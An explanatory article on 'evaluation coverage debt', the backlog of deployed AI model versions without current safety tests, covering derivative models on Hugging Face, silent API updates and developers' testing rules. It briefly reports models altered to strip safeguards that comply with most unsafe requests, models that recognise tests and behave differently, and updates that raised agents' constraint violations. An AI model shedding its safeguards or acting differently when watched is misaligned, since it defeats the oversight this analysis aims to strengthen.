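# Evaluation coverage debt: when deployed AI models outnumber tested ones

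## Model versions, their tests, and the meaning of coverage debt

Evaluation coverage debt is the backlog of AI model versions in use that lack a current, relevant safety test of their own. The phrase is not an established term, but the situation is common. Developers and outside evaluators test a particular version of a model, usually shortly before its release. Other people then retrain it, compress it and combine it with other models, while the developer keeps updating it, so the versions in use soon outnumber the tested ones.

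Safety tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner grow a virus, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or following a criminal's instructions. How much a backlog of untested versions matters depends on how often they differ from related tested versions in ways that affect safety, and on who uses them.

### How one model becomes many

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. A model version is a specific set of weights together with the settings and safeguards it runs with. The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and any tools the model can operate. Safeguards include filters that block certain requests or answers. Since all of these affect what users experience,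 one set of weights can have several versions. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, one model may likewise have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a changed model legally becomes a new model is a separate question.

A single training run produces many versions of a model, because developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. Most checkpoints are never released, but the research group EleutherAI published 154 for each of the 16 models in its Pythia collection, or 2,464 in total, so that others could study how training unfolds. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running a standard set of benchmarks on every checkpoint can cost more than the original training did.

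Once a model's weights are public, anyone with modest equipment can make derivatives from it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical questions or one company's support emails, and it can change every weight in the parent model. An adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer computing resources, because the developer keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains a small additional set that users load alongside them. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no new training data.

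Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation recognises these four relationships. Hugging Face runs the largest public repository of models. Uploaders name the parent in a description file, and the site infers the type of derivative unless the uploader states it, so the accuracy of the family records depends on what uploaders enter. The *Hub documentation* also encourages people to publish quantized copies separately, for users with limited computing power, and to document how their performance differs.

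Versions of a single model can add up quickly. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 in a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and the rest as quantized copies. Only two of those eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the tree had already reached five generations.

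Versions of hosted models multiply without leaving a record of which came from which. Users send requests to a provider's computers and never handle the weights, so the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Providers do this to make safety updates, save money or change their infrastructure, often without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives the example of quantized copies being quietly substituted for the original models.

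*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its next fragment of text. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed, which could be the model or the software serving it. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might reasonably expect the same name to mean the same model. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details when asked, although Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly.

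### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but nearly always refuse to.

Neither is simple to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That condition causes most of the difficulty in practice, because a model that refuses a task, or fails it because the tester wrote a clumsy prompt, may still have the capability. Evaluators therefore have to use better prompts, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A low score without much elicitation is weak evidence of safety.

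A model can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. If the aim is the highest average payoff, both choose badly, however good their arithmetic. The method therefore looks for the range of a propensity within which a model succeeds, whereas an ordinary capability test assumes that more ability always helps. Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach from 4 propensities to 28, with more than 8,000 test questions. So far they have checked the labelling of the questions but have not shown how any particular AI system behaves.

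A version can have a good recent result for capability and none for propensity, and a newer version may behave worse than its predecessor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and by 14.9 in the GPT family, both more than sampling error would explain. With only 40 scenarios, the smaller changes may mean little, but the two large increases show that an update can make a model less safe.

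### Light tests and full assessments

A light test is a cheap, usually automated benchmark run that helps decide whether more testing is needed. A full assessment is an in-depth evaluation with expert effort, strong elicitation and tests of the safeguards. The European Commission's chapter contains a version of both. Developers who sign up to it run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation or a change in who has access. Before a model goes on the market, they carry out a full risk assessment, whose evaluations must meet many more conditions. Elicitation must match what relevant malicious users could manage. Testers attack the safeguards, for instance by trying to fine-tune them away. The evaluation team needs technical skill, knowledge of the hazard and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The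 chapter suggests that at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Light tests now require very little computation. The paper tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Other researchers reduced the computation for HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. These shortcuts work because the differences between models tend to show up in a small share of the questions.

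They work far less well on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Each test item is a long task whose outcome varies from run to run, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the available saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 including grading. Repeating it eight times to measure the agent's reliability costs more than $75,000 for a single version. Giving each of 1,000 versions one pass would cost $9.5 million and measure only one capability.

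Tests with human participants take even more time and resources. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without access to the models, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. At full attendance, that is nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time in a properly equipped laboratory, which is too much to repeat for every quantized copy of a model. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the ordinary internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Benchmarks alone could not have shown this, because the models were already scoring very well on written biology tests.

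Expert time and materials are scarce too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers. One evaluation company considered building a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

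*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This makes older tests cheap to repeat. It helps less with testing the newest models, which perform better with more computation, so a tester who limits computation to save money may miss what they can do.

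### Defining coverage and debt

Evaluation coverage is the share of model versions in use that have a current, relevant test result of their own. A version's own result comes from testing that version, so a parent model's result does not count. The definition leaves open whether the parent's result is a good guess for the version's, which is a question for evidence. A result is relevant if the test addressed the hazard in question under settings and safeguards like those users encounter.

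It is harder to decide whether a result is still current. A result becomes outdated when the version changes, but it can also become outdated while the weights stay the same, because people find better prompts and build better tools for the model. Any cut-off date is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 more recent models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Their study covers claims about language models in general, so it doesn't establish when a result on one fixed version becomes outdated, but it is a good reason not to apply an old finding to a new model. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' trial, which took place in the summer of 2025 and appeared in February 2026, when the models it studied were already the previous generation.

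The definition can be written as a formula. Give each version in use a weight w, and let c be 1 if the version has a current, relevant result of its own and 0 if it does not. Then, adding up over all versions:

coverage = Σ(w × c) ÷ Σw

debt = Σ(w × (1 − c))

Coverage is a fraction and debt is an amount, so one can change while the other stays the same. If the number of versions grows from 1,000 to 10,000 and the number tested grows from 10 to 100, coverage by number stays at 1%, but the backlog of untested versions grows from 990 to 9,900.

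The choice of weight gives three measures. Coverage by number counts every version equally. Coverage by use weights each version by how much people use it, ideally in requests or hours, though often only download counts are available. Coverage by possible harm multiplies use by an estimate of how much damage each unit of use could do. A fourth measure, by age of the result, leaves the weights unchanged but tightens the condition on c to exclude outdated results. In practice, people often calculate the first three with results of any age because test dates are missing.

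Suppose that 1,000 versions are in use and evaluators have tested 10 of them. Those 10 account for 70% of all use, but the test results are outdated for half of that 70%. Suppose also, for illustration, that an hour with an untested version is three times as dangerous as an hour with a tested one, perhaps because some untested versions have had their safeguards removed.

| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
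|---|---|---|
| By number, any result | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| By use, any result | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| By possible harm, any result | 70 ÷ (70 + 3 × 30) | about 44% |
| By use, current results only | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |

A developer could correctly quote the 70%, and a critic the 1%. Under the strict definition, only the last row counts as evaluation coverage, and the corresponding debt is 65% of use. The example does not determine the strict figure by number, because anywhere from one to nine of the ten results could still be current.

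Each measure has a weakness. Counting versions gives twenty nearly identical quantized copies of a model twenty times the weight of the original. Weighting by use can hide a version with few users, even if one of them is trying to make a weapon. A regulator would most want the harm measure, but it relies on the least certain numbers.

Coverage debt is different from a gap in which hazards evaluators test for. If they check a model for help with cyberattacks but never for manipulation, running the same kind of test on more versions will not close that gap. It makes sense to calculate coverage separately for each hazard, since a version can have a current result for one and none for another.

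The other shortcoming is weak tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, uses "evaluation gap" to mean that today's evaluations fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world. Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it widen this gap. The gap could still be severe even if every version had a fresh result, so high coverage is only as useful as the tests behind it.

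### Hard cases

A company that downloads a tested model and runs the identical file with the same settings and safeguards is running the same version, so the existing result applies. Ten thousand such copies increase use but add no untested versions. Usually, though, the company writes its own system prompt, connects its own data, and installs its own filters or omits the developer's. It is then running a different version. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates how the risks change: a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous system may pay out the wrong refund. Evaluators do not need to repeat a capability test already run on the same bare weights unless the company has added tools, but the old results on refusals and filters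 no longer describe the system its customers use.

A quantized copy has different weights from its parent, so it counts as a separate version and stays in the backlog until somebody tests it. The copy very probably behaves like the original, but treating it as covered would assume what the test is meant to check. If the copy has few users, it will count for little in the formula anyway. Hugging Face asks for a note on performance differences, which is a start, but the note need not cover safety.

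When a provider silently updates a hosted model, the published test result no longer covers the version at that address, though outsiders continue to cite it. In the monitoring study, 29 of 189 endpoints, about 15%, showed at least one suspected change in a little over four months. Monitoring for such changes is getting cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives and reports trying it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. A detector can show that something changed, but not whether the change made the model more dangerous. A sensible rule would treat the old result as lapsed until the provider explains the change or somebody reruns at least a light test.

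Private fine-tunes are the most difficult case. If a bank trains a model on its own records and uses it internally, outsiders cannot tell whether that version exists or whether the bank has tested it. An untested version is part of the coverage debt, but outsiders cannot count it. Coverage is therefore best reported as a range. If observers can confirm current results for 35% of use, can see that 45% has none, and cannot see the remaining 20%, coverage is between 35% and 55%.

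### Where the comparison with debt holds

The debt metaphor comes from software. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021) traces "technical debt" to Cunningham in 1992 and gives a widely adopted definition of it as design choices that are expedient in the short term but make later changes more costly or impossible. Deferred testing is called test debt, which *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists among the ten most prevalent kinds of debt in AI projects.

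Software engineers also speak of "eval debt" or "evaluation debt", with a narrower meaning than coverage debt. The blog post *AI Technical Debt Is Eating Your Team Alive* (2025) uses it for product features that a team has shipped without any evaluations. *Building Evals for AI Adoption*, a talk by Rao, an engineering leader, uses it for a product that grows more sophisticated while the tools for evaluating it do not improve. Both uses concern one organisation and its own product, whereas coverage debt concerns a whole population of versions with many owners, most of whom have never dealt with one another.

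Coverage debt resembles borrowed money in that the backlog accumulates if nobody attends to it and later work builds on it, which is roughly what engineers mean by interest. *The Eval Debt Ratchet* (2026) describes a team that improved the prompt of a document summariser, checked it on five examples and deployed it on a Friday. By Monday users were complaining that the summaries left out half of each document. The team had no earlier measurements to compare with, and engineers in that position can spend weeks working out which change caused the fault. The same problem arises in a family of models built by developers who don't know each other. If a fifth-generation derivative of Granite turned out to give dangerous advice, and nobody had tested the generations in between, there would be no record of which generation introduced the fault.

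The metaphor is misleading in other respects. Unlike a financial debt, coverage debt has no creditor unless a law or a contract requires the tests, and nobody knows the total. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) considers technical debt relatively easy to manage partly because it is visible, but a private fine-tune is not visible. The harm from a skipped test may also fall on people who had no part in the decision to skip it. Some of the debt disappears when users abandon a version. Finally, a test that finds a version dangerous reduces the debt, but the danger remains until somebody acts on the result.

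## How many models on public hubs have been tested

Outsiders can count the models uploaded to a public hub, but not private fine-tunes. Hugging Face held 1.86 million models in the 2025 snapshot that Laufer and colleagues mapped. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's own August report, gives 2.96 million public repositories, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, or about 2,500 more a day. Hugging Face's documentation now gives a total of over 3 million. A repository is a folder that normally holds one model, but some hold several compressed copies, so these totals only approximate the number of model versions.

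Working out how many of these models anyone has tested is much harder. The evidence is mostly what uploaders wrote about their own models, plus a few public tables of benchmark scores that cover a tiny part of the hub.

### What people upload

Derivatives make up a large part of the hub. *hf derivatives monthly*, a public table of derivative counts, lists 134,553 for Alibaba's Qwen models. About 70% of these are adapters, 21% are fine-tunes and 7% are quantized copies. Adapters account for 97% of the derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

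The totals depend heavily on the counting rule. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The report's table of derivatives shows no merges for any of the 20 organisations it ranks, but Laufer and colleagues found some on the hub, though far fewer than other derivatives. Some uploaders also omit or conceal the parent model's name.

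People other than the parent model's developer upload most derivative models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format suited to home computers. Qwen's team published 54 of them, or about one in 500. Even if Alibaba, which develops Qwen, tested every file it released, nearly all the GGUF copies would still lack test results of their own.

If only IBM's model in the Granite family were tested, coverage by number would be 1 in 147, or 0.7%. Families also keep growing after the first release. The ten largest that Laufer and colleagues traced grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Most branching happens through fine-tunes, since people seldom build on adapters or quantized copies.

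A derivative may also have a different task from its parent. The listed task changed in 23% of the parent-child pairs the researchers examined, and derivatives tended to list fewer languages. A safety test of a multilingual text generator may have little bearing on an English-only classifier made from it, even if the classifier's page links to the result.

### What model cards say about testing

Uploaders name a model's parent in its model card, a description file that also has room for test results, known risks and advice on use. Hugging Face doesn't require anyone to fill it in. About 67% of the models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot had a card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

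On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text. In a family five generations deep, documentation is therefore likely to be thinnest for the versions furthest from the original developer's tests. However, a short card may link to a longer one, and an uploader may have run tests without mentioning them.

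*Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed count of what the cards contain. They collected data on 15 June 2024, when Hugging Face had 700,072 repositories. They excluded those with restricted access and kept models that showed signs of being ready to use, such as a listed task or ready-made loading code. That left 456,545 models. Individuals had contributed about 88% of these, and only 5.5% were used in any app on the site.

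The researchers then scanned each card for completed sections on evaluation, risks and limitations, and carbon emissions from training. Some software creates cards with placeholder headings and phrases like "More information needed", so they excluded these. Excluding them made risk documentation look much rarer than earlier research had suggested.

| Group of models | Number | Evaluation | Risks | Carbon emissions |
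|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | 456,545 | 15.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Open-source models with known size and training data | 7,092 | 23.2% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Of those, models on a large leaderboard | 789 | all, through the leaderboard | 8.7% | 1.5% |

About 73,000 of the ready-to-use models had a documented evaluation and about 384,000 did not. Only around 10,000 had substantive documentation of their risks.

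In the second group (7,092 models according to the paper's methods and tables, but 7,902 according to its abstract), models with a documented evaluation were more likely to have documented risks, even after adjustments for model size, popularity, team size and other differences. The paper describes them as 149.2% more likely, but the figure refers to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a model that would otherwise have a 6% chance of having documented risks, odds 149.2% higher correspond to a chance of about 14%.

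This is probably because careful teams fill in more of the model card, rather than because running an evaluation makes developers think about risks. Models with a carbon report had nearly nine times the odds of having documented risks, even though estimating emissions doesn't reveal whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Larger teams also documented risks more often, which fits this explanation.

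Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of the 789 entries that Chakraborti and colleagues analysed, only about 69 (8.7%) had risk documentation, and higher-scoring models were less likely to have it. Each additional standard deviation of accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds, which would mean a fall from the average of 8.7% to about 4%. Because so few models had risk documentation, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that competition for rank draws attention away from safety. Companies in this group also documented risks less often than other developers, which counts somewhat against the idea that legal exposure makes firms more careful.

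A model could count as evaluated on the leaderboard, with six scores, without having been tested on whether it would help with a crime or a weapon. The benchmarks covered school science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. One of them, TruthfulQA, did measure a propensity, the tendency to repeat popular falsehoods.

The 15.9% figure is not an estimate of evaluation coverage. It could be too high, because a card may report only accuracy or repeat the parent's results, or too low, because some developers publish their tests elsewhere. The 2.2% figure does not measure safety testing either, since someone can write a sensible paragraph about risks without running any tests. Chakraborti and colleagues counted completed sections and did not judge whether the assessments were adequate.

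Their data are also more than two years old, and the hub has since grown about fourfold, so the share would have stayed at 15.9% only if uploaders had documented about four times as many evaluations. The 7,092 models may also have become less typical, since they all had public training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that in 2025, downloads of models without disclosed training data overtook those of fully open-source models for the first time.

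### Databases of scores

Public score databases avoid some of these problems because someone other than the uploader usually runs the test, and does so in the same way for every model. But they cover only a small share of models. By the end of its first edition, the Open LLM Leaderboard had full results for 7,173 models, equal to about 1% of the repositories then on Hugging Face.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, runs a newer and far more selective example, the *Artifacts Hub*, which listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. It shows each model's score, if there is one, on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had a score of 48.6 soon after its release on 4 September, but LLaDA2.2-mini, released a day later, had none. Even if all 817 models had scores, they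 would make up less than 0.03% of the repositories on Hugging Face.

The editors choose models they think matter, so their list probably covers a much larger share of the open models that people talk to or build products on. But the index measures capability, so for safety purposes a high score is mainly a reason to test the model further.

### Where the downloads go

Most repositories have hardly any users. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. In the spring, Hugging Face found that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes about 80% of downloads to 50 publishing accounts.

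The spring report put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, while the other report put it at 85.6%. Growth cannot explain the gap, because lifetime downloads never fall and the half a million or so repositories added in the first seven months of 2026 are too few to account for it. The two reports must have counted models or downloads differently. Both show that a very small share of models gets most of the downloads, but the number of barely used models is uncertain.

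Because downloads are so concentrated, testing a small number of models could, in theory, cover a large share of them. If evaluators had current, relevant results for only the top 200 models, coverage would be about 0.01% by number of models and about 50% by downloads. Most models left in the backlog would be ones that few people have ever tried.

The trouble with ranking models by downloads is that small, older ones dominate. The AI Wire gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. This embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. It can't write a phishing email or explain how to make a poison. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none dates from 2026. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than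 100 billion account for 1%.

A testing programme that prioritised models by downloads would therefore spend much of its money on small, old components with little capacity for serious harm. It would give much lower priority to large models that can write code or plan a task, unless it also weighted downloads by possible harm.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same small model every time it starts, and Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the counts. But a cloud company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Friedman treats downloads as a sign of distribution and developer activity, not a direct measure of production use, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The public figures are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, from which Longpre and colleagues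 could remove duplicates.

Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites. The laboratory trial with beginners in biology took eight weeks for its sessions alone. A full assessment of a typical open model, even if it began on release day, could easily finish after most interest had faded, though people could still download the model.

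### Models altered to remove safeguards

Some models have relatively few downloads but deserve a high weight for possible harm, because their makers have altered them to answer requests that the original would refuse. Sokhansanj (2025) made the first large-scale attempt to count them in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and cards on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak", then removed duplicates and models that do not generate text. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts.

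The search keywords included "roleplay", which would also match models made for harmless fiction, and the search would miss an altered model whose uploader used none of the keywords. The total also includes many repackaged copies. More than half the repositories contained files in the GGUF format, and one account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total.

New altered models started to appear faster in mid-2023, and growth was sharpest in the second half of 2024. Jumps tended to follow the release of major open models, which suggests that people were ready to alter each new model as it arrived. Growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. The share of altered models built from Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

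The study couldn't trace how downloads grew, because Hugging Face publishes only past-month and all-time figures. The all-time total was 43.1 million, excluding about a tenth of the repositories, which had no figure. That is slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and models from twenty accounts received 85.8%, so a hub or regulator that wanted to examine these models could start with a short list of uploaders.

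To check whether the altered models behaved as advertised, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unaltered models. The requests covered topics such as fraud, election disinformation and instructions for crimes. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. The most common size in the collection was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a good home graphics card.

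One of the unaltered models, DeepSeek's own fine-tune of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, complied with 39% of the requests, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. DeepSeek had trained it on text from a larger model and had not set out to remove its safeguards. A light test singled it out, which a search for suspicious words would never have done.

The study also shows how much an automated test depends on its grader. Sokhansanj used language models to judge whether each answer complied, and compared their judgments on 300 answers with his own. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time. The cheaper Llama 3.3 agreed only 68.3% of the time, which would have made the results close to useless. These figures measure agreement with one person, and another reader might have judged some answers differently.

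The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is too large for grading to explain, but 80.0% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. The 20 tested models are 0.2% of the collection and were not a random sample, since the selection favoured large and recent models and took one from each family where possible. The test also measured propensity rather than capability.

Still, the result gives some basis for a harm weight. If harm rose in proportion to compliance, an hour with an altered model would count about four times as much as an hour with an ordinary one, and the 43.1 million downloads would count as much as about 180 million ordinary downloads. The weight could be much higher, since some people seek out these models because other models refuse their requests. It could also be lower if most users want fiction or frank conversation.

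Finding out which is right would require usage data that the hub does not have. Sokhansanj found 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models, and only one of them was uncensored. People seem to run other uncensored models mainly on their own computers, where no provider can see the requests or add a filter.

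## Which versions developers and outside evaluators test

The most capable models come from a small number of companies, and each company largely decides for itself which versions to test and how thoroughly. These companies have far fewer versions to test than a public hub does, but they update their models after release and run others that the public never sees, so a backlog of untested versions can still build up. Under their published rules, a jump in ability, a new release, a material change to a model, or the passage of time can trigger a test.

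### What sets off a full assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

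OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards covers the risks. This includes all of its most advanced ("frontier") models that it plans to release. It also includes agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only staff use them, and older models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI releases their weights.

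Every version covered by the framework goes through automated tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the version scores below the preset level on every test, the committee can conclude that it is below the threshold without further testing. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

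Minor updates fall outside the framework unless they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A footnote adds that models fine-tuned, quantized or distilled from a parent below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, which is usually larger. The problem with exempting minor updates is that someone has to notice an unexpected increase, and the surest way to notice it is to run a test.

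OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law. The framework lists the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for a light test, but it says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run one, so an update could still go out untested.

For models under EU law, OpenAI will also revise its safety report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks, such as further training that changes what the model can do. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need revising. It will not consider a revision necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one. At a company that releases models every few weeks, a successor may well be due at each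 six-month review, while people keep using the older model.

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes test results for each model, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Between reports, Anthropic analyses a new release separately only if it judges the release significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly.

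A release that falls short of that could wait about seven months for a Risk Report. If it came out the day after one report's cut-off date, that report might appear 30 days later without covering it, and the next might take another six months. In the meantime, outsiders would have the system card, a document on capabilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with new models and that contains much of the same evidence.

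Anthropic's earlier rules set fixed intervals for the tests themselves. The first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. Anthropic once missed the deadline by three days, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges in its published history of the policy that some early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

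The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. A model met this threshold if it had either four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic replaced this scheme in February 2026.

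Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also used fixed numbers. It aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but later versions dropped both figures. Microsoft's 2025 framework ties its first checks to stages of development. The company runs benchmarks of general ability during the main training run, after that run, and before deployment, then looks more closely at models that show frontier-level ability.

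| Rule | What sets off tests or a new report | Type of trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months since the last tests | Time | Replaced, October 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Compute, time | Replaced, February 2026 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | Time, capability | Version 3.4 |
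| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Deployment, capability | Under revision since August 2026 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A material change, or a six-monthly decision | Change, time | Published May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Compute, time | Replaced |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Stages of training, and deployment | Stage | 2025 version |

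OpenAI's main framework is changing too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds. OpenAI was still using it in September, when *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical threshold for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

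Anthropic and Google DeepMind now rely on judgement, rather than numerical rules such as a fourfold increase in computation or a three-month deadline, to decide when a model needs testing. There are good reasons for this, since computation is an imperfect guide to danger and a deadline can produce a hasty test. But an outsider who knew the figures could have checked whether a developer had failed to test when the rules required it. It is much harder to show that a company was wrong to call a model only slightly more capable.

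### Light tests and full assessments under the EU code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) combines several of these triggers in its scheme of light tests and full assessments. Measure 1.2 requires light tests throughout a model's life. The chapter suggests trigger points for them based on training computation, user access, elapsed time, stage of development, how much computation the model uses to answer and what tools it can operate. The developer has to justify its choice in its own safety framework.

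The developer also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. If the light tests, the monitoring or an incident raises concern, the developer tests the model more widely or deeply, or begins a full assessment.

A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the serious risks that the model could pose, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market, and again under conditions set out in Measure 7.6 of the code. OpenAI's rules on revising its reports, which cover material changes and six-monthly decisions, are its way of meeting those conditions. The developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

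Suppose a developer runs a light test at every update. Two months after release, it trains the model further on code, and the light test shows a sharp rise in hacking ability. The developer would then redo the cybersecurity part of the full assessment. It could keep the biological weapons results if the new training gave no reason to doubt them.

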